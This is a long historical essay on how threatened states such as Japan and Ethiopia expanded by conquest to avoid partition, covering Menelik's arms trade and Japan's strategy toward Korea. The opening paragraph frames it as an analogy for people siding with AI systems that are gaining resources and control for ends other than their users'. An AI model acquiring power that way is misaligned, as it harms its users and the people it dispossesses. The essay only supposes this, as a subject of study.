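# Threatened states that escaped partition by conquering their neighbours, and whether people would side with expanding AI systems

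## The danger of partition and the option of conquest

In the second half of the nineteenth century, a few strong states divided most of Africa and much of Asia among themselves. Japan and Ethiopia were two of the few countries in their path that stayed independent. Both also conquered neighbouring lands in those years. Japan took Taiwan and then Korea. Menelik II, king of Shewa in central Ethiopia and from 1889 emperor of the whole country, took the lands that now make up southern Ethiopia. Their independence and their conquests may be connected, since a country that fears conquest might make itself safer by conquering somebody else. If AI systems were one day gaining resources and control for ends other than their users' own, people could reason in the same way and help those systems dispossess others in the hope of being spared.

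### Partition and compensation

Partition is the division of a weaker country's territory among stronger ones, usually by agreement between them. The agreement makes partition especially dangerous for a small country between large rivals. Such a country can often count on each rival to keep the others out, but it loses that protection when the rivals settle their quarrel by sharing its territory. They can accept this because of compensation, in which one great power receives land to match another's gain so that neither pulls ahead. Schroeder (1975), in *The "Balance of Power" System*, counted compensation among the ordinary ways of reaching an equilibrium between states.

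The first partition of Poland, in 1772, shows how partition worked. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire. Austria disliked Russia's gains and seemed close to joining the war, and Frederick II of Prussia expected to be dragged in if it did. Austrian troops had meanwhile cordoned off several Polish districts on the Hungarian border. Frederick discussed this in a letter of February 1771 to his envoy in Saint Petersburg, printed in *Correspondence Preceding the First Partition of Poland* (GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents). He reported up to ninety-seven villages inside the cordon and concluded that keeping Poland whole was no longer the issue. He was worried about the balance between Austria and Prussia, and proposed to restore it by occupying "some little province of Poland" himself, citing "old claims which the archives will produce for me". He wrote that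 the Poles were "the only party which would have a right to cry out", and in his view they had forfeited that right. A week later he suggested that Russia should gain equally.

The three powers signed their treaty on 5 August 1772. Russia took the largest area, in the north-east, and Austria took the south-east, including Galicia. Prussia's share was the smallest, but it contained most of Royal Prussia, the strip of land between two existing Prussian provinces. According to GHDI, Poland lost about a third of its people and almost a third of its land.

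Frederick had a financial motive as well as a concern for balance. In his memoirs, excerpted in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Division of Poland*, he wrote with satisfaction about the tolls he could now collect on the Vistula river. Maria Theresa of Austria's account better shows the pressure that such a bargain puts on a ruler. Her own troops had made the first seizures, yet in a letter in the same collection she called the partition "a blot on my whole reign". She wrote that she had refused it many times and gave in because she faced isolation and the threat of war with Russia and Prussia together. A ruler could detest the arrangement and still join it, because the alternative was to stand alone against two neighbours who had already agreed. Further partitions in 1793 and 1795 ended the Polish state.

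### Treaty ports and unequal treaties

In East Asia the powers at first took less land and more control. Britain and France defeated China in the Opium Wars (1839–42 and 1856–60) and imposed what historians call the treaty port system. *The Meiji Generation*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge history of the Japanese empire, gives it four features:

- China opened named ports to foreign trade.
- Foreigners set the tariffs on that trade, collected them and passed the money to the Chinese government.
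- Westerners in China answered to the laws of their home countries, a privilege known as extraterritoriality, which Chinese people in the West did not enjoy.
- Most-favoured-nation clauses gave every treaty power whatever any one of them managed to obtain.

The last feature did for commercial rights roughly what compensation did for land. Each successful new demand on China benefited all the powers, so none could get ahead of the others by pressing China. Russia, however, did take territory, using China's defeats to negotiate a border that gave it a long Pacific coast.

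An unequal treaty was one imposed by force that took away a country's control of its tariffs and its jurisdiction over foreigners. Japan's came in two steps. Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with modern warships in 1853 and returned the next year to get a treaty signed. The terms in DocsTeach's *Treaty of Kanagawa* look modest. The ports of Shimoda and Hakodate would receive American ships and supply them with wood, water, provisions and coal.

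The treaty that the American consul Townsend Harris negotiated in 1858, while China was losing its second war, went much further. Its text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Amity and Commerce*

The 1858 commercial treaty between the United States and Japan, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, a collection of diplomatic documents kept in Tokyo, set dates for opening Kanagawa, Nagasaki, Niigata and Hyogo. An attached tariff fixed the duties on American goods, and Japan could not raise them. American consular courts tried Americans accused of crimes against Japanese people under American law. Japan could post consuls in American ports but got no courts there. Either government could ask for revision after July 1872, but the database's version leaves the changes to commissioners from both sides, so Japan could not end the terms alone. But the treaty also allowed Japan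 to buy warships and arms in the United States and hire American military experts. Other powers soon obtained similar treaties.

Japan kept its territory and its government, so none of this was partition. But its leaders had watched Western trade and Russian territory expand at China's expense, and according to *The Meiji Generation*, they concluded that Japan would be next.

### Protectorates and the Berlin rule

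A protectorate is a state that keeps its ruler but hands its foreign relations to a stronger power. The stronger power needs few troops or officials to control it, and rival governments have to deal with the protector instead of the local ruler. In Africa in the 1880s, becoming a protectorate was often the first step towards becoming a colony.

Delegates from fourteen states met in Berlin between November 1884 and February 1885 to agree on trade along the Congo and Niger rivers and on rules for new claims. They consulted no African representatives. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference*, they left specific borders to later deals between pairs of powers. Many people believe instead that the delegates divided up the map of Africa in Berlin.

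The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa*, in "The World and Japan" Database, set two rules for new claims on the African coast. Article 34 required a power that took new land there, or assumed a protectorate, to notify the other signatories so that they could make claims of their own. Article 35 required the signatories to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where they had agreed on it, freedom of trade. This requirement is the principle of effective occupation. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, it meant that raising a flag was no longer enough, and the need for real control drew the colonial powers inland.

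The wording is narrower than that account suggests. Both articles cover only the coasts. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that European powers later claimed land in the interior without showing effective occupation. Article 35 also leaves out protectorates, which Article 34 names. A power that held a treaty of protection therefore had to do little more than send a letter to the other signatories, and the letter did not go to the ruler whose country it concerned.

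Ethiopia faced this danger in 1889, when Menelik signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy. The Italian text of Article XVII obliged him to conduct his foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed him to (Lozano Alonso, 2023, *La construcción imperial de la Etiopía contemporánea bajo Menelik II*). Italy announced a protectorate. According to Lozano Alonso, Britain and France accepted it and only Russia refused. Menelik renounced the treaty in 1893.

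The Berlin act also suggests why recognition mattered. It extended free trade eastwards to the Indian Ocean, but in the lands of "an independent Sovereign State" the rule applied only with that state's approval, so a government that the powers accepted as sovereign could refuse it.

### What a threatened state could do

A government in this position had several courses open to it, and it could try more than one at once.

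A threatened state could reform its army, finances and laws until it was too strong to divide. Reform took decades, and it could alarm the neighbours it was meant to deter. Poland adopted a liberal constitution in 1791. Russia and Prussia sent troops to help its opponents, and the second partition followed.

A threatened state could play its rivals against each other, as Menelik did when he cultivated France and Russia while Italy pressed him. That worked only until the rivals reached an agreement. The state could also accept a protector, giving up control of its foreign policy to save its throne. Or it could fight to make occupation harder, though the results of this were also uncertain. Ethiopian troops destroyed a column of 500 Italian soldiers at Dogali in 1887, and the Italian parliament responded by voting more money for war. China resisted repeatedly and had to accept harsher treaties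 after each defeat.

The remaining option was to expand. A threatened state that does this takes land or people from weaker neighbours, and either becomes safer or believes it will.

The first condition rules out secure empires such as Britain's, which had other reasons to grow. Prussia in 1772 is a borderline case. Frederick complained that his kingdom was too weak to hold the balance between Austria and Russia, but nobody was proposing to divide Prussia, and he joined those two powers in dividing Poland. The definition mentions people as well as land because taxpayers, labourers and soldiers could be worth more to a conqueror than the land they lived on. Its last clause is deliberately broad enough to include rulers who conquered for other reasons and ended up safer, as well as those who wrongly believed that conquest would make them safer.

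Conquest was supposed to bring safety in three ways:

- **It pays for weapons.** Conquered land yields goods and taxes that buy arms, such as the rifles Menelik's army carried when it defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896.
- **It keeps rivals at a distance.** A state can occupy the ground from which an enemy might attack it, the area that the Japanese statesman Yamagata Aritomo in 1890 called the line of interest.
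- **It wins recognition as a power.** Governments with empires might treat another conqueror as a fellow claimant instead of a prize, and Menelik put a claim of this kind to them in a circular letter of 1891.

A single conquest doesn't necessarily do all of this. A poor province on a likely invasion route adds distance but no money, while a rich one deep in the interior may add money but no distance.

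### Japan, 1853–1910, and Ethiopia, 1865–1908

The two countries rebuilt their states and conquered their neighbours in different orders. Until 1868 Japan was divided into semi-independent domains under the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers. The samurai who overthrew the shoguns rebuilt the state before they fought abroad. *The Meiji Generation* presents this order as deliberate, and cites an 1873 document in which Okubo Toshimichi, one of the new leaders, put revision of the treaties first and added that "the Korean business comes after that".

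Ethiopia was an old Christian kingdom whose regional lords had largely ignored their monarch from 1769 until Tewodros II subdued them in the 1850s. Menelik began as one of these regional rulers. Going by Lozano Alonso's dates, he had been conquering his southern neighbours for more than a decade before he became emperor and Italy became his chief enemy.

**Japan**

- **1853–54:** Perry's warships arrive, and Japan signs the Treaty of Kanagawa.
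- **1858:** The Harris treaty fixes Japan's tariffs and sets up American consular courts.
- **1868:** Samurai from the outlying domains overthrow the shogunate and govern in the name of the young Emperor Meiji.
- **1871–73:** Senior officials tour Europe and America to study Western institutions.
- **1873:** The government introduces conscription.
- **1876:** Japan imposes an unequal treaty of its own on Korea.
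- **1889–90:** Japan adopts a constitution and opens its first parliament.
- **1894:** On 16 July Britain agrees to give up its consular courts in Japan, with effect from 1899. On 25 July Japan goes to war with China over Korea.
- **1895:** China cedes Taiwan.
- **1902:** Japan and Britain form an alliance.
- **1904–05:** Japan defeats Russia and makes Korea a protectorate.
- **1910:** Japan annexes Korea.

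**Ethiopia**

- **1865:** Menelik escapes from captivity under Tewodros II and sets out to reclaim the throne of Shewa.
- **1868:** A British expedition defeats Tewodros, who kills himself, and then withdraws.
- **1875–76:** Menelik conquers the Gurage, south of Shewa. In the north, Emperor Yohannes IV defeats two Egyptian invasions.
- **1878:** Menelik submits to Yohannes, who recognises him as a king.
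- **1882–86:** Shewa defeats the rival kingdom of Gojjam, then takes the Oromo lands of the south-west and, after hard fighting, Arsi.
- **1887:** Menelik annexes the trading city of Harar.
- **1889:** Yohannes dies of wounds from a battle with Sudanese forces. Menelik becomes emperor and signs the Treaty of Wuchale.
- **1890:** Italy declares its colony of Eritrea on the Red Sea coast.
- **1893:** Menelik renounces the treaty.
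- **1895–96:** Italy invades, and Menelik's army defeats it at Adwa.
- **1897:** Menelik's forces conquer the southern kingdom of Kaffa, and he signs border agreements with Britain and France.
- **1908:** Ethiopia and Italy sign a convention on the border with Italian Somaliland.

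## Conquest as a way to pay for weapons: Menelik's southern campaigns

Menelik could not make modern rifles in Shewa, and his own highlands produced little that European arms dealers would accept as payment. The goods that sold on the coast were ivory, coffee, gold and civet (a musky secretion used in perfume), and they came from the lands of the Oromo, the Gurage and other peoples to the south and south-west. *The Rise of the Kingdom of Shoa* (Darkwah, 1966) traces a cycle in which Menelik conquered land to get these goods, sold them for firearms and used the firearms to conquer more land. He had to pay for each new shipment of guns, so his armies pushed on towards the places the ivory and gold came from.

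### How a campaign turned into rifles

A campaign cost the Shewan treasury little because most of the soldiers were farmers who brought their own food and weapons. They went willingly, since a man who fought well could win booty, promotion or even a governorship. The king took two-thirds of whatever the army brought home, and the conquered districts paid him tribute in ivory, civet, musk, gold and coin. No Shewan subject could lawfully trade in ivory, gold or firearms, so the wealth accumulated with the king, who was buying guns.

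His caravans then carried the goods to the coast. According to Darkwah, one that a French trader named Arnoux led in 1876 had 165 camels carrying 2,100 kilograms of ivory, 1,300 of civet, 6,900 of coffee and nearly 2,000 hides. Arnoux valued Menelik's goods at about 200,000 francs, but they never reached a buyer. Egypt then held the port of Zeila, and its governor there seized the cargo and jailed Arnoux for three months. Menelik went on to encourage the French to open a port at Obock and the Italians at Assab, because he paid for weapons with ivory and needed a route to the sea that no enemy controlled.

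Most of the revenue figures are estimates. In 1886 the subject provinces paid about 70,000 thalers a year in coin (the thaler was a silver dollar used in the region's trade), and Harar owed another 30,000 after its conquest. Darkwah put the total tribute, in goods and coin, at 200,000 thalers a year or more, compared with perhaps 30,000 from taxes on trade. Menelik could not spend all of this on guns, because until 1889 nearly all his gold went to his overlord, Emperor Yohannes IV, as tribute to keep the peace. He paid for guns mostly with ivory and coffee.

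Slaves brought in relatively little money directly. The law forbade Christians to sell them, and Menelik taxed the trade instead. By the 1880s he took one thaler for each slave who passed through Shewa and another for each one sold there. The highest estimate, from the 1840s, is 8,000 to 10,000 slaves a year, which would have yielded at most about 10,000 thalers in transit dues. But the same caravans carried slaves and ivory, and Menelik believed that merchants would come less often if they could not bring slaves. He announced that he had abolished the trade and presented himself to European governments as an abolitionist, but did nothing to enforce the ban. Darkwah considers the announcement largely propaganda to obtain firearms. As many slaves reached the coast after the conquests as before them.

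The cycle also depended on Europeans selling guns to Menelik but not to the people he was attacking. Britain tried to keep guns out of north-east Africa, but its 1884 and 1886 agreements with France covered the peoples near the coast and left out Ethiopia and Shewa. When Britain protested in 1888, the French foreign minister agreed that it made sense to disarm the small chiefs, but replied that Yohannes and Menelik were powerful independent princes who would buy from Italy or someone else if France refused them. Inside his frontiers, Menelik kept firearms away from hostile Oromo groups, and even European travellers needed his permission to carry a gun for protection.

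### The campaigns, with and without rifles

Menelik's first southern conquests owed little to modern weapons. In the years after an Italian Geographical Society expedition reached Shewa in 1876, he got only 447 firearms from Italian sources. He had already led an army into northern Gurage in 1875, and he went back in October 1876. By one account, he returned from the second campaign with hundreds of slaves and large herds of cattle, but the Italian traveller Antonio Cecchi reported that Menelik lost about a third of his army and withdrew. Menelik did not control all of Gurage until 1889.

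By September 1878 the Oromo kingdom of Jimma was sending Menelik tribute, which allowed its rulers, among them Abba Jifar II, to keep their throne. According to Darkwah, Menelik had these early successes because Shewa could field more men than any single neighbour, and because Oromo groups that were at war with each other rarely joined forces against it.

The most valuable target was the Gibe valley in the south-west, which lay close to the sources of the trade goods. Gojjam, the highland kingdom north-west of Shewa, also wanted it and had been sending armies there since the 1850s. The two kingdoms fought at Embabo in June 1882. According to Lozano Alonso, Gojjam had the advantage in firearms, but Shewa's cavalry crushed its army. Menelik's men captured Tekle Haymanot, the king of Gojjam, and two of his sons. Yohannes intervened to free them and took most of the northern province of Wollo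 from Menelik, but accepted Menelik's claim to the south-west.

So Menelik won the region that would pay for his rifles before he had many of them. The Italian envoy Pietro Antonelli arranged a delivery of 2,000 Remingtons, which reached Menelik late that year. At about the same time, a French trader sold him 2,000 muskets and 200 breech-loaders.

Once Gojjam was no longer an obstacle, Menelik's Oromo general Gobana Dacche took the western Oromo lands as far as Wallaga by 1886. Historians usually describe this as an easy conquest, but Caulk's *Firearms and Princely Power in Ethiopia in the Nineteenth Century* (1972) cites Oromo traditions of a closer contest, in which mounted spearmen still held their own against Menelik's forces in the mid-1880s.

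Arsi, to the south-east, is the clearest case of firearms deciding a campaign. The Arsi Oromo were numerous and more united than most of their neighbours. They attacked Shewan camps at night and withdrew before the soldiers could respond. One attack in 1886 killed about 700 men. Menelik needed six expeditions, the first in 1881 or 1882 and the last at the end of 1886, and the first four achieved very little. On 6 September 1886 a Shewan army killed at least 6,000 Arsi in a single battle. Arsi informants later told the French writer Martial de Salviac that the number was 12,000. Shewan troops also mutilated prisoners. Lozano Alonso describes the fighting as spears and arrows against guns, and Darkwah also attributes the final outcome to Shewa's weapons.

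Harar, a trading city halfway to the coast, lay beyond Arsi. In January 1887 Menelik's army beat the emir's troops at Chelenqo in about half an hour. Harar was one of the region's main arms markets, and in 1888 its customs were worth an estimated 20,000 thalers a year. Menelik made his cousin Makonnen its governor.

Wolayta and Kaffa came later, when Menelik was already emperor. He campaigned in Wolayta in 1894. Kaffa had probably paid him tribute briefly around 1882 and then stopped. In 1887 Menelik told the French explorer Jules Borelli that Borelli could go to any territory under his control except Kaffa, because it refused to pay. Menelik's armies conquered Kaffa only in 1897, after a long campaign. The conquest of Kaffa therefore came too late to help arm the soldiers who fought at Adwa in 1896, and Wolayta could have contributed only in the two years before the battle.

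### How many rifles, and who paid for them

The counts of Menelik's firearms do not agree, partly because they measure different things.

| Date | Firearms | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| October 1888 | At least 50,000 men with European guns | Antonelli, in Darkwah |
| 1889 | About 33,400 guns and rifles in known consignments | Darkwah |
| 1889 | At least 60,000 guns of all kinds | Darkwah |
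| February 1896 | About 34,000 acquired with Italian help | Italian officials, in Caulk |
| March 1896 | About 70,000 rifles at Adwa | Milkias and Metaferia (2005), in *The Battle of Adwa* |
| March 1896 | About 80,000 men with rifles at Adwa | Lozano Alonso |

Darkwah's two totals for 1889 differ because the lower one leaves out shipments for which he had no figures, including everything sold by Léon Chefneux, a major French dealer. His estimate that Menelik could equip at least half his fighting force looks too high. By Darkwah's own account, Shewa could raise between 150,000 and 196,000 men, and 60,000 guns would have armed 31 to 40 per cent of them.

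Lozano Alonso reports that in 1887 Italy offered Menelik 5,000 rifles to stay neutral if it went to war with Yohannes, on condition that he did not use them against Italians. In September 1888 an Italian envoy set out for Shewa with 62 rifles. The War Ministry in Rome had refused to give the envoy 80,000 cartridges because Menelik had not attacked Yohannes. In January 1889 Antonelli arrived with 4,700 Remingtons and another 268 guns as presents for Menelik and his nobles. These shipments add up to 5,030 guns, so Italy seems to have delivered roughly what it had promised, a year or more late.

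It is harder to say whether Menelik paid for the guns. Italian officials called their arms shipments gifts. Darkwah argues that they used the word as diplomatic cover because Britain was trying to ban the trade, and that Menelik paid for nearly all of the guns in ivory and other goods. His evidence is good for the earlier deliveries. In 1884 Menelik promised to send Antonelli full payment for some rifles with a later caravan. In January 1886 Antonelli reported that he had arranged a shipment of 966 tusks, as part of what Menelik owed him and others. But both letters predate 1887, when Italy promised Menelik rifles in return for his neutrality, and those rifles may really have been free.

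The letters also show that Menelik bought on credit, though other dealers wanted payment in advance. The French trader Jules Brémond took an advance of about 80,000 francs for 6,000 rifles. British reports had valued the shipment at 36,000 francs when it left Marseille. A trader named Pino took 6,000 thalers from Gobana but failed to deliver the guns. He could not repay the money, so he had to serve in Gobana's army. After 1889 Menelik looked for larger sums abroad. In a chapter of Milkias and Metaferia's book, Zewde Gabre-Selassie lists foreign loans and trade among the ways Menelik financed his weapons.

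Conquest supplied some weapons directly. At Harar, Menelik took the weapons that the Egyptian garrison had left to the emir, which by the highest reports included four Krupp cannon and two million cartridges. Some of the guns used on his side at Adwa had probably never belonged to him. Yohannes had about 60,000 rifles when he died, according to Lozano Alonso. The British had given Yohannes arms in 1868 for letting their troops through his territory, and he later set up a small gun factory in Tigray. Some of that stock must have stayed with the northern lords who marched with Menelik in 1896.

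Southern ivory and coffee probably paid for most of the guns that Menelik acquired before 1889. They must have paid for a smaller share of the arsenal at Adwa, which also drew on loans and northern stocks. Italy contributed a very large part of that arsenal. Officials who compiled a list in February 1896 counted over 14,000 muzzle-loaders, as many Remingtons, and 5,800 Vetterli rifles and carbines. Caulk calls their records very incomplete, yet the total equals nearly half the rifles that Ethiopian soldiers carried against Italy three weeks later.

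### From the throne to Adwa

Menelik did not have to fight Yohannes for the throne. In the late 1880s, by Caulk's figures, each had more than 100,000 men and several tens of thousands of firearms, and neither risked a decisive battle. A settlement of 1882 had placed Menelik next in line if Yohannes's son died without children. The son died childless in 1888, and Yohannes died in March 1889. But Caulk argues that by this time no one could compete for national leadership without a large stock of firearms, above all breech-loading rifles.

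Antonelli arrived in January 1889 with the Remingtons and instructions to sign a treaty at once if Menelik became emperor. He and Menelik signed it at Wuchale that year. It recognised Italian rule from the Red Sea to the Mareb river and so divided the Tigrinya-speaking people between two states. Italy and Menelik quarrelled over Article XVII, because only the Italian text bound Menelik to deal with other governments through Italy.

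Milkias and Metaferia hold that Antonelli deliberately led Menelik to believe that the two texts had the same meaning. Darkwah found earlier letters in French and Italian archives in which Menelik appears to ask for a protectorate, and he suspects that the Europeans who wrote or translated them made up the requests. French traders would have done so to get their government's support, and the Italians to get a pretext for a colony.

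The difference between the two texts led to war because Italy had already announced its protectorate to the other powers, based on its own version. Italy would have had to withdraw that claim if it accepted the Amharic text. Menelik tried to settle the matter peacefully and renounced the treaty when Italy would not give way.

The Italian government under Francesco Crispi then encouraged the nobles of Tigray to rebel. Their leading figure, Mangesha Yohannes, cooperated at first, but the others refused and he submitted to Menelik again. In 1895 Italian troops crossed the Mareb and took the town of Adigrat.

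Italy lost about 1,600 men, a quarter of its forces in Tigray, in the first large battle, at Amba Alagi on 7 December 1895. Menelik then besieged the Italian fort at Mekelle but gave up largely because he was struggling to feed his army. He moved to Adwa, and General Oreste Baratieri marched against him there.

Milkias and Metaferia estimate that the Ethiopian side had about 90,000 people, 20,000 of them without guns, and 40 cannon against Italy's 56. Lozano Alonso writes that nearly 100,000 Ethiopian soldiers faced 20,000 on the Italian side, including 11,000 Eritreans, and that Italy had 52 cannon. His list of Ethiopian troops by commander adds up to 139,000, so some of the contingents are probably too large. Baratieri had expected to face about 50,000.

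On the night before 1 March 1896, three Italian brigades advanced through the mountains, and a fourth followed in reserve. Their maps were poor, and the map-makers had confused two places with similar names. General Albertone's brigade, on the left, occupied a hill several miles from where Baratieri wanted it, and the Ethiopians surrounded it. They then surrounded the other brigades in turn, firing from cover before charging with swords and spears. Albertone surrendered at about eleven in the morning. Generals Arimondi and Dabormida died, and General Ellena, who commanded the reserve, escaped wounded. The Ethiopians also suffered badly, especially when Italian artillery hit them in close formation.

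Ethiopian soldiers carried a mixture of older European rifles, and the Italians had better ones. But Augustus Wylde, a British writer who interviewed the Ethiopian commanders, reported that the soldiers shot well at up to 600 yards and seldom wasted a cartridge. Without tens of thousands of these rifles, Menelik could hardly have destroyed an army with modern artillery, though Baratieri made this much easier by dividing his force.

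The south supplied soldiers as well as ivory. According to Lozano Alonso, Makonnen brought 25,000 riflemen from Harar, the largest force after Menelik's own. Milkias and Metaferia describe them as a mixture of Amhara, Oromo and Gurage. Menelik's central troops were similarly mixed. Oromo horsemen from Wallaga, which Menelik had held for only ten years, joined the attack on Dabormida's brigade. The total number of southern soldiers cannot be calculated, because the figures are grouped by commander and settlers from Shewa served in the same units as local men.

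Menelik had recruited in this way for years. According to Darkwah, war captives and new recruits made up almost all of his royal troops in the 1880s, and the core of the provincial garrisons was mostly Oromo. But he also had to man and supply garrisons in the provinces he conquered. At least 50,000 soldiers served in them during that decade, and the state supported them with the land and labour of local farmers under what became the neftenya system.

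### Which enemy Menelik had in mind

Menelik was expanding south before Italy occupied Massawa, its main port on the Red Sea, in 1885, three years after Embabo, so keeping Italy out may not have been his original motive. Shewan rulers had been taking Oromo land for generations. His grandfather Sahle Selassie, who ruled from 1813 to 1847, also pushed south and south-west, and Darkwah finds that both men were motivated by religion, trade and the wish to restore an empire. Sahle Selassie owned European guns, but he brought them out on feast days to impress his subjects and did not use them in war.

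For most of his reign in Shewa, Menelik's most dangerous enemies were other Ethiopians. In 1878 Yohannes invaded and forced him to pay tribute, supply troops and promise to bar Europeans from the road to the coast within two years. Menelik signed, but then encouraged arms traders to come. Yohannes also supported rebels in Menelik's provinces and built up Gojjam as a counterweight, crowning its ruler king in January 1881 with a title that covered lands in the south-west. Darkwah concludes that Menelik trusted his own military strength more than any peace agreement.

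Zewde Gabre-Selassie's account, which divides Menelik's foreign policy into three phases, is consistent with this. Until 1878 Menelik was securing Shewa and its surroundings, and from 1878 to 1889 he was managing Yohannes while waiting for the crown. Defending his enlarged empire became the main purpose only after 1889.

This explains the campaigns in the Gibe valley and the western Oromo lands better than any European threat does. Menelik feared Yohannes and conquered partly to make himself safer from him. He still had the weapons he had collected for that rivalry when Italy became the enemy. Gurage and Arsi fit this pattern less well, because the trade route through them to Harar was itself a reason to conquer them.

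Harar is the best case for the other view. Egypt had occupied the city in 1875, and Menelik had worried about Egyptian encirclement. When the Egyptians began to leave in 1884, France and Italy both prepared to replace them. Menelik asked Antonelli in 1885 what Italy intended. In April 1886 the emir had every member of an Italian expedition killed, which gave Italy a reason to invade. Menelik took the city nine months later and wrote to the Italian commissioner at Assab within two days of the battle. He also wanted the trade, and in May 1887 he asked the king of Italy to help him obtain Zeila so that goods from as far away as Kaffa could reach the sea.

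Menelik had given the Italian king a different reason in 1885, writing that Harar had once belonged to his ancestors. *A History of Ethiopia* (Marcus, 1994) makes this idea central, presenting the southern expansion as Ethiopia's return to regions it had abandoned in the seventeenth century. Marcus thinks the soldiers were inspired by the hope of booty and the belief that they were recovering Christian land. This belief was certainly real. In 1879 Menelik led an army to Lake Zway, where tradition held that the church had hidden its treasures from a Muslim invasion in the sixteenth century. He had no boats to reach the islands, so he laid waste to the shore and went home.

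The old empire, however, is too broad an explanation. It could justify nearly any campaign in the south, so it does not explain why Menelik attacked Gojjam's sphere in one year and Harar in another. It was also a useful justification to give in a letter to a European king, much like Frederick II's old claims on Poland.

Menelik's campaigns of the 1890s, in the Ogaden from 1891, Wolayta in 1894 and Kaffa in 1897, came as European colonies were closing in on Ethiopia from several sides. Britain, France or Italy, with whom he would sign border treaties, might soon take any land he left alone, which probably explains some of the hurry. The older motives also remained. Famine between 1888 and 1892 had sent highland soldiers south in search of food and plunder, and in Menelik's view, Kaffa had been refusing him tribute for well over a decade.

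## Conquest as a way to keep rivals at a distance: Japan and Korea

Menelik's southern provinces supplied goods that he could sell for rifles. Korea looked much less profitable to the first Japanese journalists who went there. In March 1876 one of them described bare hills, low earthen houses and an economy of ginseng and a little tobacco. He saw "neither value in defeating this country nor profit in subduing it" (translated by Babicz in *Race, Civilization, and National Security*). Japan nevertheless fought China and then Russia over Korea in the next thirty years, and annexed it in 1910. Japanese leaders usually gave Korea's location as the reason.

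### Yamagata's two lines

In March 1890, Yamagata Aritomo, Japan's prime minister and the builder of its conscript army, circulated a memorandum on foreign policy to his cabinet. He wrote that every country had two lines to defend. Its line of sovereignty was its border. Its line of interest took in the area outside the border from which foreign troops could threaten it. He argued that a country could no longer stay independent by guarding only the first line, and that Korea lay at the centre of Japan's line of interest. He used the same two terms before Japan's first parliament later that year.

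Until then the army had planned to fight invaders in Japan. *The Background of the National-Defense Strategy Conversion in Japan* (Muranaka 2004) reports that Yamagata's plans of the 1870s relied on coastal guns to close Tokyo Bay and the main straits. In 1888 he still meant to defeat an enemy after it had landed, by moving troops quickly to meet it. Part of the new idea came from Lorenz von Stein, a political scientist in Vienna, whom Yamagata visited during a European tour and asked to comment on his plans. Stein's reply of June 1889 distinguished a state's sphere of power, the territory it protects by force, from its sphere of interest, the foreign conditions on which the survival of that territory depends. Yamagata turned these conditions into a geographical area.

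Muranaka's calculation shows why a soldier might draw that area around Korea. The port of Pusan is about 60 kilometres from the Japanese island of Tsushima. An enemy fleet could cross in two hours, while Japanese warships would need five hours from Shimonoseki and six and a half from Sasebo. Enemy troops within 70 to 100 kilometres of Pusan by rail could therefore reach Tsushima before the Japanese navy did. Japan also needed time to bring up soldiers from Kumamoto and Hiroshima, which extends the danger zone some 300 kilometres, to roughly the 38th parallel. The calculation assumes railways, which Korea did not have in 1890, but it explains why coastal guns no longer seemed enough.

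Yamagata wanted Japan and China to guarantee Korea's neutrality as "common protectors", with other powers endorsing the agreement. He named Switzerland, Belgium, Serbia and Luxembourg as models, and did not propose annexing Korea. Stein had advised much the same, writing that Japan needed Korea to be neutral but did not need to occupy it.

Both men, however, allowed for the use of force. Stein thought Japan should oppose with all its strength anyone who disturbed Korean neutrality, and Yamagata wrote that a country might have to use force to get its way inside its line of interest. Neither considered what Koreans wanted. The plan also required more trust in treaties than Yamagata had. In 1880 he had written that strong countries used international law as a cover for their own gain, and that weak ones could only use it to plead their case.

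### From a refused letter to annexation

Japan's dispute with Korea began over diplomatic rank. In the winter of 1868–69, envoys from Tsushima, the domain that handled relations with Korea, brought a letter announcing Japan's new imperial government. Korean officials refused to accept it because it broke with the customary form and contained a character for "emperor" that they reserved for the ruler of China.

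By 1873 part of the Japanese government wanted to send Saigo Takamori, one of the leaders of the 1868 revolution, to Seoul. Saigo expected the Koreans to kill him, which would give Japan a reason to invade. Okubo Toshimichi and other officials who had just returned from Europe got the mission cancelled, and Saigo resigned. They objected more to the timing than to the aim, since Okubo wanted treaty revision first. The supporters of invasion complained mainly of an insult, and Korea itself posed no military danger to Japan.

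Japan turned to naval pressure instead. Its warships held firing exercises off Pusan in May 1875, and in September the gunboat *Unyo* approached Kanghwa Island, on the sea route to Seoul. Korean batteries opened fire and the ship fired back. The captain reported that he had been looking for drinking water, but Muranaka does not regard the clash as an accident. Tokyo told its envoy to accept a commercial treaty in place of compensation for the attack on the ship, and Korea signed in February 1876. The treaty opened Korean ports to Japanese trade and described Korea as self-governing, which Japan took to mean independent and therefore outside China's authority.

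Within a few years Japanese writers were describing the treaty as a defence against Russia. In August 1880 a writer in the newspaper *Chōya shinbun* warned that Japan might lose Tsushima and the Oki Islands if Russia absorbed Korea. He wrote that by supporting Korean independence, "we are building our Great Wall".

Korean soldiers who had gone almost a year without their rice pay mutinied in Seoul in July 1882. A crowd joined them, burned the Japanese legation and killed several Japanese. Japan demanded an indemnity of 500,000 yen and quarters for a legation guard. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Japan–Korea Treaty of 1905*, its claims also led to the trade regulations of 1883, which ended Korea's control of tariffs on trade with Japan. But China gained more from the crisis. Koketsu recounts in *Japanese Diplomacy and the Sino-Korean Suzerain-Vassal Relationship* that China sent warships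 and then signed trade rules that called Korea its "tributary kingdom". In June 1883 Yamagata told his government that it had to treat China as the likely enemy.

In December 1884 Korean reformers seized power in Seoul with Japanese help, and Chinese troops crushed them within days. Japan and China then agreed at Tianjin, in April 1885, that each would notify the other before sending soldiers to Korea and withdraw them once the trouble was over. The agreement gave Japan the same formal right as China to send an army, though Japan had taken no land.

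Japan used that right in 1894, sending its own troops after the Korean government asked China for help against a peasant rebellion. They seized the royal palace in July, and two days later the Japanese navy sank a ship carrying Chinese reinforcements. By October Japan had driven the Chinese army out of Korea, and in November it took Port Arthur, a fortress in southern Manchuria. Japan's official reason for fighting was China's interference in Korea, but Paine, in *The Impact of the Sino-Japanese War (1894–5) on Russian Foreign Policy*, argues that the Japanese government was more afraid of whoever would replace China there, and expected that to be Russia. In the peace treaty of April 1895, China gave up its claims over Korea and ceded Taiwan and the Liaodong peninsula, where Port Arthur stands.

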